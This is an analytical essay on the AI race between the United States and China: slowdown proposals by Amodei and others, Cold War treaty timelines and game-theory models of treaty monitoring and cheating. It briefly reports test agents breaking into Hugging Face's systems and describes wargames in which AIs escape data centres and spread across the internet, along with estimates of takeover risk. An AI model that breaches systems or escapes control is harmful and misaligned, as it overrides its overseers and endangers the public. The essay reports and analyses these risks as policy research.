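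Safety work may also help companies recruit, which would offset some of the friction it causes. Krishnan worries that talented young researchers will avoid companies with a lot of compliance work. A reader replied that the strong researchers he knows want to build AGI with some care, and that many of them have moved to Anthropic. Amodei also says safety practices help Anthropic recruit, though he has an obvious interest in saying so.

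Alexander argues that some safety rules could help the United States in the race. SB 53 makes developers report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and chips that report their location would make smuggling harder. Krishnan answers that companies already guard models worth billions, and that Chinese progress did not seem to depend on theft when he wrote. American agencies have since alleged distillation, which uses ordinary access to a model, so better protection of the model's parameters would not prevent it.

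They agree that some rules are expensive. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in decisions to assess its effects every year. The law burdens the use of AI, which is where Alexander expects China to compete hardest.

### Slowing down and stopping

None of these sums covers a pause in capability work. Alexander treats a pause separately because most of its supporters want a treaty that also binds China.

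Each month of a halt takes a month off the time the follower needs to catch up. With ten times the follower's compute, a leader that stopped for three months would have 5.7 months of its 8.7-month lead left. In Gan's model, the leader regains about half of the lost ground within five months of resuming, but the slowdown from a permanent rule does not fade. A short halt can therefore reduce the lead less in the long run than a small but lasting slowdown, provided that nothing decisive happens in the meantime.

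Slowing down uses up less of a lead than stopping. If the leader worked at half speed, 12 months of progress would take 24. Under the same assumptions, its lead would shrink towards 2.8 months and stay there, because a follower that relies on copying also slows down when there is less to copy. The leader would gain a year for safety work and still be ahead. This would not work at a compute ratio of four to one, because the follower's own research would match the half-speed leader's and the lead would eventually disappear. Parrack's proposal for the United States uses the same logic.

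If the leader slowed to half speed, an American rival two months behind with the same amount of compute would pass it in less than four months.

### Amodei's proposal

In September 2026, Amodei argued for slowing down after a difficult summer for the industry. Agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Then, on 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were racing straight to AI that improves itself (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*).

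Four days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. His plan had three steps:

1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators the access an employee would have. Anthropic committed to this at once, without waiting for others.
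2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, and he thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones.

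The plan limits how far democracies should slow. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises the limit as the size of American companies' lead over Chinese ones. According to *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (观察者网, 2026), a Chinese news report, Reuters understood it to mean slowing only as far as the United States can keep its lead. On Bauschard's reading, a country with a seven-month lead could delay by seven months and end up level with its rival, while on the Reuters reading it would have to end the delay sooner. Amodei's statement that pacing would not sacrifice the American lead fits the Reuters reading better.

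Neither version easily yields an extra year or two, because most estimates of the American lead fall between two and ten months. So Amodei also asked for tighter limits on chip sales and distillation, which he believed would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes this prediction in order to attack it. Unless China slows down too, the plan depends on widening the American lead before using it.

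### Support from companies, objections from Trump

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI voiced support within days. Altman promised outside evaluators the same kind of access. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that he also told employees OpenAI was considering slowing down. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had taken the opposite position a month earlier. The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026), a conservative commentary, quotes him warning that any policy slowing American releases "even by a month" could endanger American leadership.

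President Trump rejected an AI slowdown on 13 September, telling reporters, "Whoever wins AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also portrayed the campaign for a slowdown as a conspiracy that helps China, while Chinese state media called it an American strategy of containment (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, said OpenAI and Anthropic could slow down by themselves if they thought their models were dangerous.

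On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Developers of frontier models should have four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after release, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
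- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator checks them again.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups.

The accord adds no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that companies should police themselves. It also has no provisions on the pace of development, so a company could comply while moving as fast as it can. Its measures resemble Amodei's first step and the rules whose burden Alexander estimated, but it omits the limits on speed in Amodei's second step, which would use up some of the lead.

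### What the companies did

In the second week of September OpenAI delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen safeguards. It also decided not to go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. A company that delays a launch loses revenue and some of its reputation for being first, but the delay need not slow its research, since staff can keep using the finished model internally.

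Anthropic was speeding up over the same period. On 5 November the Associated Press reported an independent monitoring group's finding that the company was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as a year before (ABC News, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). This is awkward for Anthropic, whose head had called for restraint eight weeks earlier, but it doesn't prove that the company ignored his advice. Most of the period covered by the finding came before the essay, and faster AI tools would have sped up the company's work even if it had held back somewhat.

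On 30 November, news outlets gave different accounts of a pause at Anthropic. CNN reported that the company was pausing the general release of new advanced models to improve safety (Eadicicco, 2026), while the Associated Press reported that it was delaying the training of its latest model over safety concerns (Ortutay, 2026). Both drew on *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay that Amodei (2026) published that day.

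In it, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, quotes him as saying the delay was meant to improve "the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment". No particular incident prompted the delay, and it did not affect models already on sale. More than 100 technical employees moved from building more capable models to work such as alignment. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reported that Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones.

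This was a delay to one training run and a transfer of staff, not a halt in development, which Amodei calls "both infeasible and undesirable" in the same essay. Holding back a release is a separate measure. It keeps customers and distillers from using the newest model, but the company can still use it for its own research.

### How much of the lead six weeks uses

Raschka measured the best Chinese open-weight model as 93 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 3 December. A six-week delay is almost half of that gap and about a sixth of the eight months that CAISI measured in the spring. Anthropic probably loses less of its lead than either fraction suggests, because its researchers can find better methods while the run is on hold and use them in January. Kaplan has said that such methods account for most of the recent progress.

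The delay is also small compared with the acceleration. Even if all capability work had stopped for six weeks, a company working at twice last year's speed would still make as much progress in a year as it would have made in 92 weeks at last year's speed.

Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't. His deeper objection is to its strategy of staying at the front and setting an example that others must follow, because such a leader encourages rivals to race faster as well as to copy its safety practices. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field and that a company can set an example from second place, although less effectively.

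These cases come from two companies over less than three months, after a public scandal, and most of the evidence about them is the companies' own statements. They show that a leader with a margin of a few months can give up several weeks of it without any agreement, but not that a leader with 12 or 24 months would give up more. That leader might give up the same fraction, which would be several months, or the same six weeks, if that is what its security work needs. It might also feel safe enough to put the extra time into new products.

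GPT-4's 14-month lead, the largest on record, doesn't settle this either. It fell in 2023 and 2024, when extra time was of little use for safety work if Amodei is right about the models of that period. No lead has been that large since models became useful for studying the dangers. Another lead that large would also carry a risk. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by the research group FP Analytics that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it believed that American companies were close to AGI.

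### Chinese rivals and American ones

Companies usually mention China when they explain why they can't slow down. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei called the argument that American restraint would let China jump ahead "absolutely correct". He was more relaxed in November. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the second essay, the United States has a big enough advantage to take reasonable precautions.

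The measurements support the later view, at least for short delays, since an American competitor would have caught a leader that lost two months in the spring before a Chinese one did. A company whose domestic rival is six weeks behind would lose its own lead after a six-week delay, even if the national lead were six months.

This is presumably why Amodei's second step is for American companies to slow down together. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before it worked on safety. That is true of audits and tests, which each company can adopt alone. A shared limit on speed is much harder without the government, because competitors that agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law.

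Competition with China influences American companies' safety decisions mainly through US policy. Trump opposes a slowdown because he wants to stay ahead of China, and without his support the companies may be unable to make an agreement that would ease the competitive pressure between them. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, also found Congress divided and thought major safety legislation unlikely before a serious incident.

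The leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model waits for its rival to catch up so that both can advance together, which would require some confidence that the rival will cooperate. Anthropic set its restart for January regardless of what OpenAI or Google does. Sacks advises worried companies to simply slow down, but each company that followed this advice would be in the position of the lone careful company in Gan's model, whose rivals slow down only partly. Amodei now proposes a law that would block any company from training or deploying models above certain levels of ability until the models' safety had improved to match. The law would bind all American developers at once, so they would be spending their lead over China.

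## Whether more time brings an agreement between rivals

If an agreement also bound Chinese developers, American developers could slow down by more than their lead over China. The strongest argument for longer timelines is that such an agreement depends on several kinds of work, all of which take years.

Before rivals can reach an agreement, diplomats have to settle what it would limit, and the American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI only in May 2024. Engineers have to build devices that show what a data centre is doing without revealing its owner's secrets. Scott Alexander estimated in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that this would take one to two years. Officials want to see the other side keep small promises before they stake their country's security on large ones. Political leaders have to fear the technology enough to accept the drawbacks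 of limits, and that fear often comes only after something has gone wrong. If AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, the earliest of Forethought's three dates, one year remains for all of this. The other two dates, 2035 and 2045, leave nine and 19 years.

The nuclear arms control of the Cold War is the closest precedent for judging whether those years would be enough.

### How long the Cold War treaties took

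| Treaty | Talks opened | Signed | Time taken | What moved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | August 1963 | 4 years 9 months | the Cuban missile crisis, and a narrower ban that needed no inspectors |
| SALT I | November 1969 | May 1972 | 2 years 6 months | satellites and the Soviet build-up |
| INF Treaty | October 1980 | December 1987 | 7 years 2 months | a new Soviet leader and less intrusive inspections |
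| START I | June 1982 | July 1991 | 9 years 1 month | the same leader, and inspection methods from the INF Treaty |

The average is just under six years. None of these negotiations would fit into one year, and START would narrowly miss a nine-year deadline.

The test-ban talks began with a plan to stop all nuclear tests, after scientists from both blocs had agreed on how monitoring stations could detect explosions. For four years the governments argued over how often foreign inspectors could visit the sites of suspicious tremors. By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three visits a year and the United States wanted seven, and they never agreed on a number. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both leaders, and in July 1963 the negotiators left underground tests, the kind that required inspectors, out of the treaty and then finished it in ten days.

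SALT I, which limited missile launchers and missile defences, was signed more than eight years after President Johnson proposed a freeze on long-range bombers and missiles in January 1964. It looks quick only when measured from the opening of the talks, which the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 delayed by more than a year.

The INF Treaty eliminated all American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles. Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks in November 1983, when new American missiles arrived in West Germany, and returned almost 16 months later, in the week that Mikhail Gorbachev took power. The talks on START, which cut long-range arsenals, went through the same interruption. By the time the two governments signed START, inspectors had been checking compliance with the INF Treaty for three years.

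Negotiating for longer did not by itself produce treaties. NATO and the Warsaw Pact discussed troop cuts in central Europe from October 1973 to February 1989 without signing an agreement. New talks on conventional forces opened the next month and led to a treaty in 20 months, because Gorbachev's government had become willing to admit inspectors and give up more weapons than NATO did. The six-year average also covers only talks that succeeded, so it understates how long a government should expect to wait for a treaty.

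Earlier groundwork made the final stages faster. The negotiators of the 1963 test ban could finish in ten days because four years of argument had shown them which tests they could detect from abroad.

### Monitoring that gives away too much

Governments could save enormous sums by agreeing not to arm, but they rarely make such agreements. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because inspections reveal more than compliance. Inspectors who check a base for banned weapons also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman reject the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can allow inspections.

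Their model has one state that could arm in secret and another that watches it. Leaving out the small discount for delay, the first state keeps its word if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the agreement creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, G is what the cheat gains by becoming newly armed, and k is the cost of trying. Suppose that S is 10, G is 40 and k is 0.5. If a secret effort has a 5% chance of success per period, the other side needs to detect about 11% of unfinished efforts each period. It needs to detect 28% if the chance of success is 10%, and 69% if the chance is 20%.

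AI that speeds up AI research raises the chance that a secret project succeeds between checks, so a fast takeoff requires much closer monitoring than a slow one. This is a reason to expect rivals to reach agreement more easily when progress is slow, regardless of when expert-level AI arrives.

Too much monitoring can also prevent an agreement. If monitoring would give the watching state too large a military advantage, that state would rather use the advantage than keep the agreement, and the other state, expecting this, refuses to be monitored. If one side needs more openness to be reassured than the other can safely allow, no agreement is possible, however long they talk.

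Iraq and the United States disputed weapons inspections for twelve years, from the Gulf War to the invasion of 2003. Throughout that time, inspections thorough enough to satisfy Washington would also have helped it overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but the office that hid them also guarded Saddam, and the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build and spies could count them. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military work, so limits on aircraft would have needed inspectors. Britain refused inspectors because they would have found its stocks of war material dangerously low.

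Better monitoring methods can ease the conflict, and then time matters a great deal. Coe and Vaynman think that Johnson's 1964 freeze failed and the similar SALT I succeeded because satellites had improved in between, which let each side count the other's launchers without entering its territory. An INF agreement needed inspectors because the missiles were small and moved around on trucks. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. From 1986 it worked on a narrower scheme that gave inspectors access to a single production plant. A sensor at the exit would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of the others made there. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength.

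AI combines the easy and the hard cases. Large data centres are like battleships, slow to build and hard to hide. Algorithms are more like aircraft factories, and Coe and Vaynman say cyber weapons are harder to limit than warships because cyber weapons are hard to tell apart from civilian products. An inspector who looked closely enough to see what a company was training might also learn its methods, which are a large part of the leader's advantage. Extra years help only if engineers use them to find a way to separate these two kinds of information, as the sensor did.

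### New leaders and crises

In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, or roughly seven per decade, including those imposed on defeated countries, such as the Treaty of Versailles. She attributes the timing of agreements to political upheaval inside one of the rivals. A government that is sure its adversary will cheat won't sign an agreement. If a new leader or a domestic crisis makes it less sure, the possible gains become worth the risk, provided that the agreement comes with strict monitoring.

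Vaynman opens with September 1987, when Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel and argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. In Moscow, Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity and the Iran–Contra scandal. Neither side trusted the other, but they signed the INF Treaty three months later. Vaynman thinks their doubts probably helped them reach the agreement.

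If she is right, a longer timeline improves the odds of an agreement mainly because it contains more such moments. If, for illustration, there were a 10% chance of one each year, the chance of at least one would be 27% over three years, 61% over nine and 86% over 19. The next one with a known date is January 2029, when a new American president takes office, which is too late for a timeline that ends in 2027 or 2028.

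Even when a political opening comes, an agreement has to be ready to sign. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo says his group, the AI Futures Project, has run about 100 role-playing exercises in which players act as governments and companies. Players acting as presidents often raced for most of the game and then changed course after a shock, such as an AI escaping from a data centre, but by then it was usually too late. In about four games, the major powers did shut down most data centres together, but a rogue AI was already moving between computers on the internet. The games show how people who think a lot about AI expect leaders to behave, which is weak evidence of how real leaders would behave. Still, the pattern matches 1962 and 1963, except that four years of technical work had come before that crisis.

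The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group sceptical of arms control, objects that hostile governments will not limit the weapons their aims depend on. It adds that the US government tends to protect the negotiating process, so it is slow to call out violations and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. Coe and Vaynman's model partly answers the first objection, because with close enough monitoring a hostile government gains little by cheating and nobody has to trust it. But the model assumes that the watching state responds as soon as it sees a violation, which the institute says often doesn't happen in practice.

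### Whether near-parity helps

According to an old argument in arms control, rivals come to terms once neither is clearly ahead, because a leader won't give up its advantage and a follower won't accept being permanently behind. If this is true, the shrinking lead that alarms people who want to move quickly would make an agreement more likely.

In June 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, Bernard Baruch proposed at the United Nations that an international authority should own or control all dangerous atomic work. The United States would give up its bombs after the controls were in place, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet government wanted everyone to ban and destroy the weapons first and arrange controls afterwards. Under Baruch's terms, it would have had to stop its own project while the Americans still had their bombs, and the Americans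 would still have known how to build more after giving them up. It abstained when the UN commission voted that December, and it tested a bomb in August 1949. Guerreschi, who leads a campaign for an AI treaty on Baruch's model, hopes that Trump will succeed where Truman failed. Trump would face the same difficulty, since the leading country would again be asking the one behind it to stop.

SALT is the contrasting case. In 1964 the United States had about four intercontinental missiles for every Soviet one, and Johnson's proposed freeze produced no agreement. The two countries signed SALT in 1972, when each was ahead in something. The Soviet Union had 1,618 intercontinental missile launchers built or under construction, against 1,054 American ones, but the United States still had about twice as many strategic warheads.

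However, this is the same pair of dates that Coe and Vaynman use to show the effect of satellites. Both the balance and the monitoring changed between 1964 and 1972, so the comparison cannot say which mattered. More cases help:

| Case | Balance | Acceptable way to monitor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | unequal | yes, spies and newspapers | agreement after 12 weeks |
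| Baruch Plan, 1946 | American monopoly | no | none |
| Test ban, 1963 | United States far ahead | yes, except underground | agreement, with underground tests left out |
| Missile freeze, 1964 | United States far ahead | not yet good enough | none |
| SALT I, 1972 | roughly equal | yes, satellites | agreement |
| INF, first round, 1980–83 | Soviet lead in these missiles | no | Soviet walkout |
| INF, second round, 1985–87 | smaller Soviet lead | yes, limited inspections | agreement |

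The quality of monitoring matches the result in every row of the table, but parity does not. The naval treaty set unequal limits, allowing Japan three tons of battleship for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States, and the START talks collapsed in 1983 even though the two long-range arsenals were roughly equal. The table favors the monitoring theory, because Coe and Vaynman chose most of these cases to illustrate it and knew how each negotiation ended when they judged the quality of monitoring. The balance of forces may also have mattered in the INF talks. The Soviet Union gave up 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, a trade that Moscow had little reason to consider before the American missiles reached Europe.

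Governments also sign agreements for reasons other than a fair balance. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, identifies disarmament, stability and advantage as aims, and finds that the Nixon administration pursued several at once in the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, adds that the superpowers used arms control to protect their joint dominance from challengers. Two leading AI powers might value an agreement for the same reason. A long timeline that brings in more serious developers would make their joint dominance harder to keep.

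The follower's expectations may explain its willingness to agree better than the size of the gap does. In 1946 and 1964, the Soviet government could expect to catch up, so a freeze would have locked in a deficit that a few more years of work would remove. By 1972 it had caught up. A follower that expects to fall further behind would gain from an early agreement. Alexander uses this reasoning to argue that China would accept a deal, since its leaders believe they are losing the race and an enforced tie would suit them.

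On this reading, a shrinking lead doesn't steadily improve the odds of an agreement. China has a reason to settle now if it fears that automated research will soon put the Americans out of reach, and a reason to settle later if it has caught up. In the years between, while it expects Chinese chips to close the gap, it does better by waiting. There are signs that Beijing prefers to build its own chips. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, attributes the scarcity of Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200 chips to China's effort to develop its own, though he thinks China's chips are probably many years behind.

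A country can also offer to give up part of its lead in return for an agreement. The plan that Kokotajlo's group proposes would have the United States give up its lead in algorithms, by publishing nearly all research, and keep its lead in compute. Kokotajlo calls this a serious concession to China and part of why China might agree. Publishing would also weaken the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe, because inspectors can't steal methods that are already public. But if the two countries were near parity in algorithms, the United States would no longer have this concession to offer, or a reason to withhold it.

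### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 before December, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. AI came up at the last two of these meetings, and the evidence for what they agreed varies in quality:

| Date | What they agreed | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| 26 September | a channel for handling AI-related incidents | statements by both governments |
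| 26 September | to call the technology "super intelligence" | the White House |
| 19 November | "minimum guardrails" | Trump, in an interview with NBC |
| 20 November | humans must take part in military decisions that use AI | Bessent, in an interview with CNBC |

The evidence is strongest for the September channel. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that both governments announced it on the same day, after a three-day summit. They also planned an AI-specific dialogue for November and a memorandum on preventing military crises. The Chinese foreign ministry's one-page statement gave few details. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the report of an agreement on vocabulary comes from the White House. Trump's administration had already adopted the term.

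The November results rest on remarks by American officials. In BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump says of the word "minimum" that "we didn't get into the definition". Bessent was more specific the next day, saying the two presidents had agreed that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. This goes further than Joe Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A promise of this kind is easy to make, because nobody outside an army can see whether a human approved its decision.

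None of these steps limits what anyone may train or how fast. The closest Cold War counterpart is the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments agreed to set up in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline lowers the risk of accidental war, so it counts as arms control under Vaynman's broad definition, but it leaves each side free to build what it likes. The test-ban treaty followed the hotline agreement within seven weeks, although its negotiators had been at work since 1958. The first limits on missile numbers took another nine years.

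Competition continued during the talks. The Commerce Department announced tighter controls on chips and rented computing power three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the new rule took effect on the day of the meeting. Bessent said that the rivalry would not affect the military understanding, and that American labs needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Rivalry during negotiations is normal, and the United States began putting several warheads on each missile in 1970, during the SALT talks. The chip rule matters more for its effect on Chinese expectations. It could make an early deal more attractive to Beijing by convincing it that it will fall further behind, or less attractive by convincing it that it can rely only on its own chips.

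China's top diplomat said in June that China was speeding up the creation of a global organisation for cooperation on AI, according to Semafor, which cited CNBC. This would be a different route from a deal between the two leading powers. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

The two governments have moved from a first official conversation to an incident channel in a little over two years. That is respectable progress for early diplomacy by Cold War standards, but they have not yet begun to negotiate the kind of limits that took an average of six years to agree on in that period.

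### Plan A's timetable

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project on 9 July 2026, is the most detailed attempt to describe how such limits could come about. Its scenario is meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened, but an agreement between the United States and China delays it to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the proposal would also force AI companies to be more open and would spread power among more companies and countries.

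Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, sets out the scenario year by year:

| Year | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2027 | Congress passes a transparency law that changes little |
| 2028 | AI becomes the biggest issue in the presidential election |
| 2029 | The United States proposes an agreement and China accepts. Owners of large data centres declare their chips, and all new training stops |
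| 2030 | Research restarts, in the open and under common rules |
| 2035 | AI matches top human experts in every field, and developers pause |
| 2040 | Regulators allow a careful advance towards superintelligence |

The two governments go from proposal to mutual inspection in a single year, 2029, whereas the INF talks took seven years to get there. This is easier because the first measures are crude but quick to check. The scheme relies on counting and inspecting chips, so neither government has to trust the other's claims.

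The ten-year delay is a compromise. Kokotajlo says his group's modelling found that the best length was close to ten years, and that he would lengthen the pause if alignment research were going badly and shorten it if the agreement looked about to collapse. He thinks even ten years would probably be too short for human researchers alone, so the plan depends on AI systems at the level of top experts doing most of the research during the pause, while developers keep them under close control.

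### The odds its authors give it

The authors think that the plan will probably not happen. Hamamoto reports the ranges that five of them gave for what the United States will do, along with estimates by one of the five, Eli Lifland, of how each course would turn out if the attempt began in early 2029:

| Course | Chance that it happens | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future |
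|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, a verified slowdown with China | 3–15% | 72% | 42% |
| Sabotage China's programme and use the time gained for safety | 8–15% | 50% | 25% |
| Slow down through domestic regulation | 8–25% | 45% | 25% |
| The leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 40% | 20% |
| Race at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 25% | 10% |

The second row uses the estimate for physical sabotage, which carries a high risk of war. Lifland says he is not at all confident in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A beats the other four. If the figures are right, moving ten percentage points of probability from the race to Plan A would cut the overall risk of a takeover by almost five points.

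The summary of Kokotajlo's July interview with 80,000 Hours gives a different figure, a 5 to 20% chance of Plan A "or something like it". The difference may come from the looser definition or from changes of mind. Lawfare's introduction to its own interview with him mentions that he had already revised his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan. Kokotajlo also cites a risk of total catastrophe of about 15% even if governments carry out Plan A, while Lifland's figure implies a 28% risk of takeover. The people most committed to the plan therefore think it would leave considerable danger.

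Critics mostly object that the plan is politically unrealistic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, lists among the main objections that America would never do it and that China would never do it, and replies that anyone who believes either should start looking for an alternative. Semafor compared the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set politics and greed aside. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues more specifically that the Communist Party considers technological self-reliance essential to its own security and sees AI as a way to strengthen the state, so fear of losing the race is only one of its motives. A Chinese government that thinks this way might reject an enforced tie that left the United States with more compute.

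The authors' odds are therefore low but not zero, and they apply to a timeline on which an agreement in 2029 comes in time. That assumption now looks doubtful. In the scenario, AI research is automated in 2030 if nobody acts. In July Kokotajlo's median was the end of 2028, and his group's November forecast points to 2027. On that forecast, an agreement in 2029 would come a year or more after the automation it is meant to prevent.

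Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Because Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, he expects an American slowdown to slow China as well. In Gan's model, American developers with ten times China's compute could work at half speed and stay ahead. During six years of negotiation, they would make only as much progress as in three years at full speed. That would leave enough time to negotiate if expert-level AI were otherwise at least three years away, but the AI Futures Project now expects it sooner than that.

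## Whether an agreement lasts as computing power grows

A treaty can also fail after governments have signed it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 with no successor. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), the main obstacles to extending it were Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's growing arsenal. Politics could also end an agreement to pause AI development. Even without a political dispute, such an agreement would weaken, because companies would keep installing chips during the pause, and each new chip would make a secret advance quicker.

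### Why each side is tempted to cheat

Gan measures this effect with a game between a leader and a follower that is six months behind. Each government either pauses its capability research or secretly continues it. Gan gives survival a value of 1 and control over what happens afterwards a value of 4, which the two countries split equally unless one of them breaks out and the other doesn't respond. Continuing development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. These assumptions produce four payoffs:

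| Outcome for a government | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation: both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Breakout: it advances and the rival doesn't respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Contested race: both advance | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waiting: it pauses while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each government does better by advancing, whatever its rival does. If the rival pauses, advancing brings a payoff of 3.2 instead of 2.5, and if the rival advances, it brings 1.0 instead of 0.6. Both governments therefore advance and get 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

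Now suppose that inspectors uncover secret advances at an average rate of *m* findings a month. A finding helps only if it comes within the response window *w*, the time the compliant government has before it loses its position. The chance of a timely finding is 1 − e^(−mw). The compliant government then restarts its own programme, since a contested race is worth more to it than waiting. A cheat therefore gets 1.0 if the inspectors find out in time and 3.2 if they don't. Cheating does not pay as long as

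2.5 ≥ (1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0 + e^(−mw) × 3.2,

which rearranges to

m ≥ ln(2.2 / 1.5) / w = 0.383 / w.

With a 12-month window, the least monitoring that deters a breakout is 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average.

Monitoring also lowers each government's payoff, by an amount Gan sets at 27*m*. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither government will accept monitoring that lowers its payoff by more than 1.5, and *m* cannot exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.056. An agreement can hold only if the monitoring needed to deter violations is within this limit, which requires a response window of at least 6.89 months.

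Deterrence in this sense is weak. At the minimum level of monitoring, a secret advance would still succeed 68% of the time, and a government would be deterred only because failure would do it so much harm. A 50% chance of catching a cheat within 12 months would require 0.058 findings a month, slightly more than either government would pay for. Leaders who want to be nearly certain of catching cheats before they stake their country's security on a treaty could not afford one at these prices. Gan also notes that both governments could still end up racing, so affordable monitoring makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

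### The shrinking response window

The response window is the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. As long as both sides comply, the capability gap stays the same. Under Gan's assumptions about compute, however, the follower's potential research speed doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating two years into the pause has the same gap to close as on the first day, but its own research runs four times as fast.

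| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

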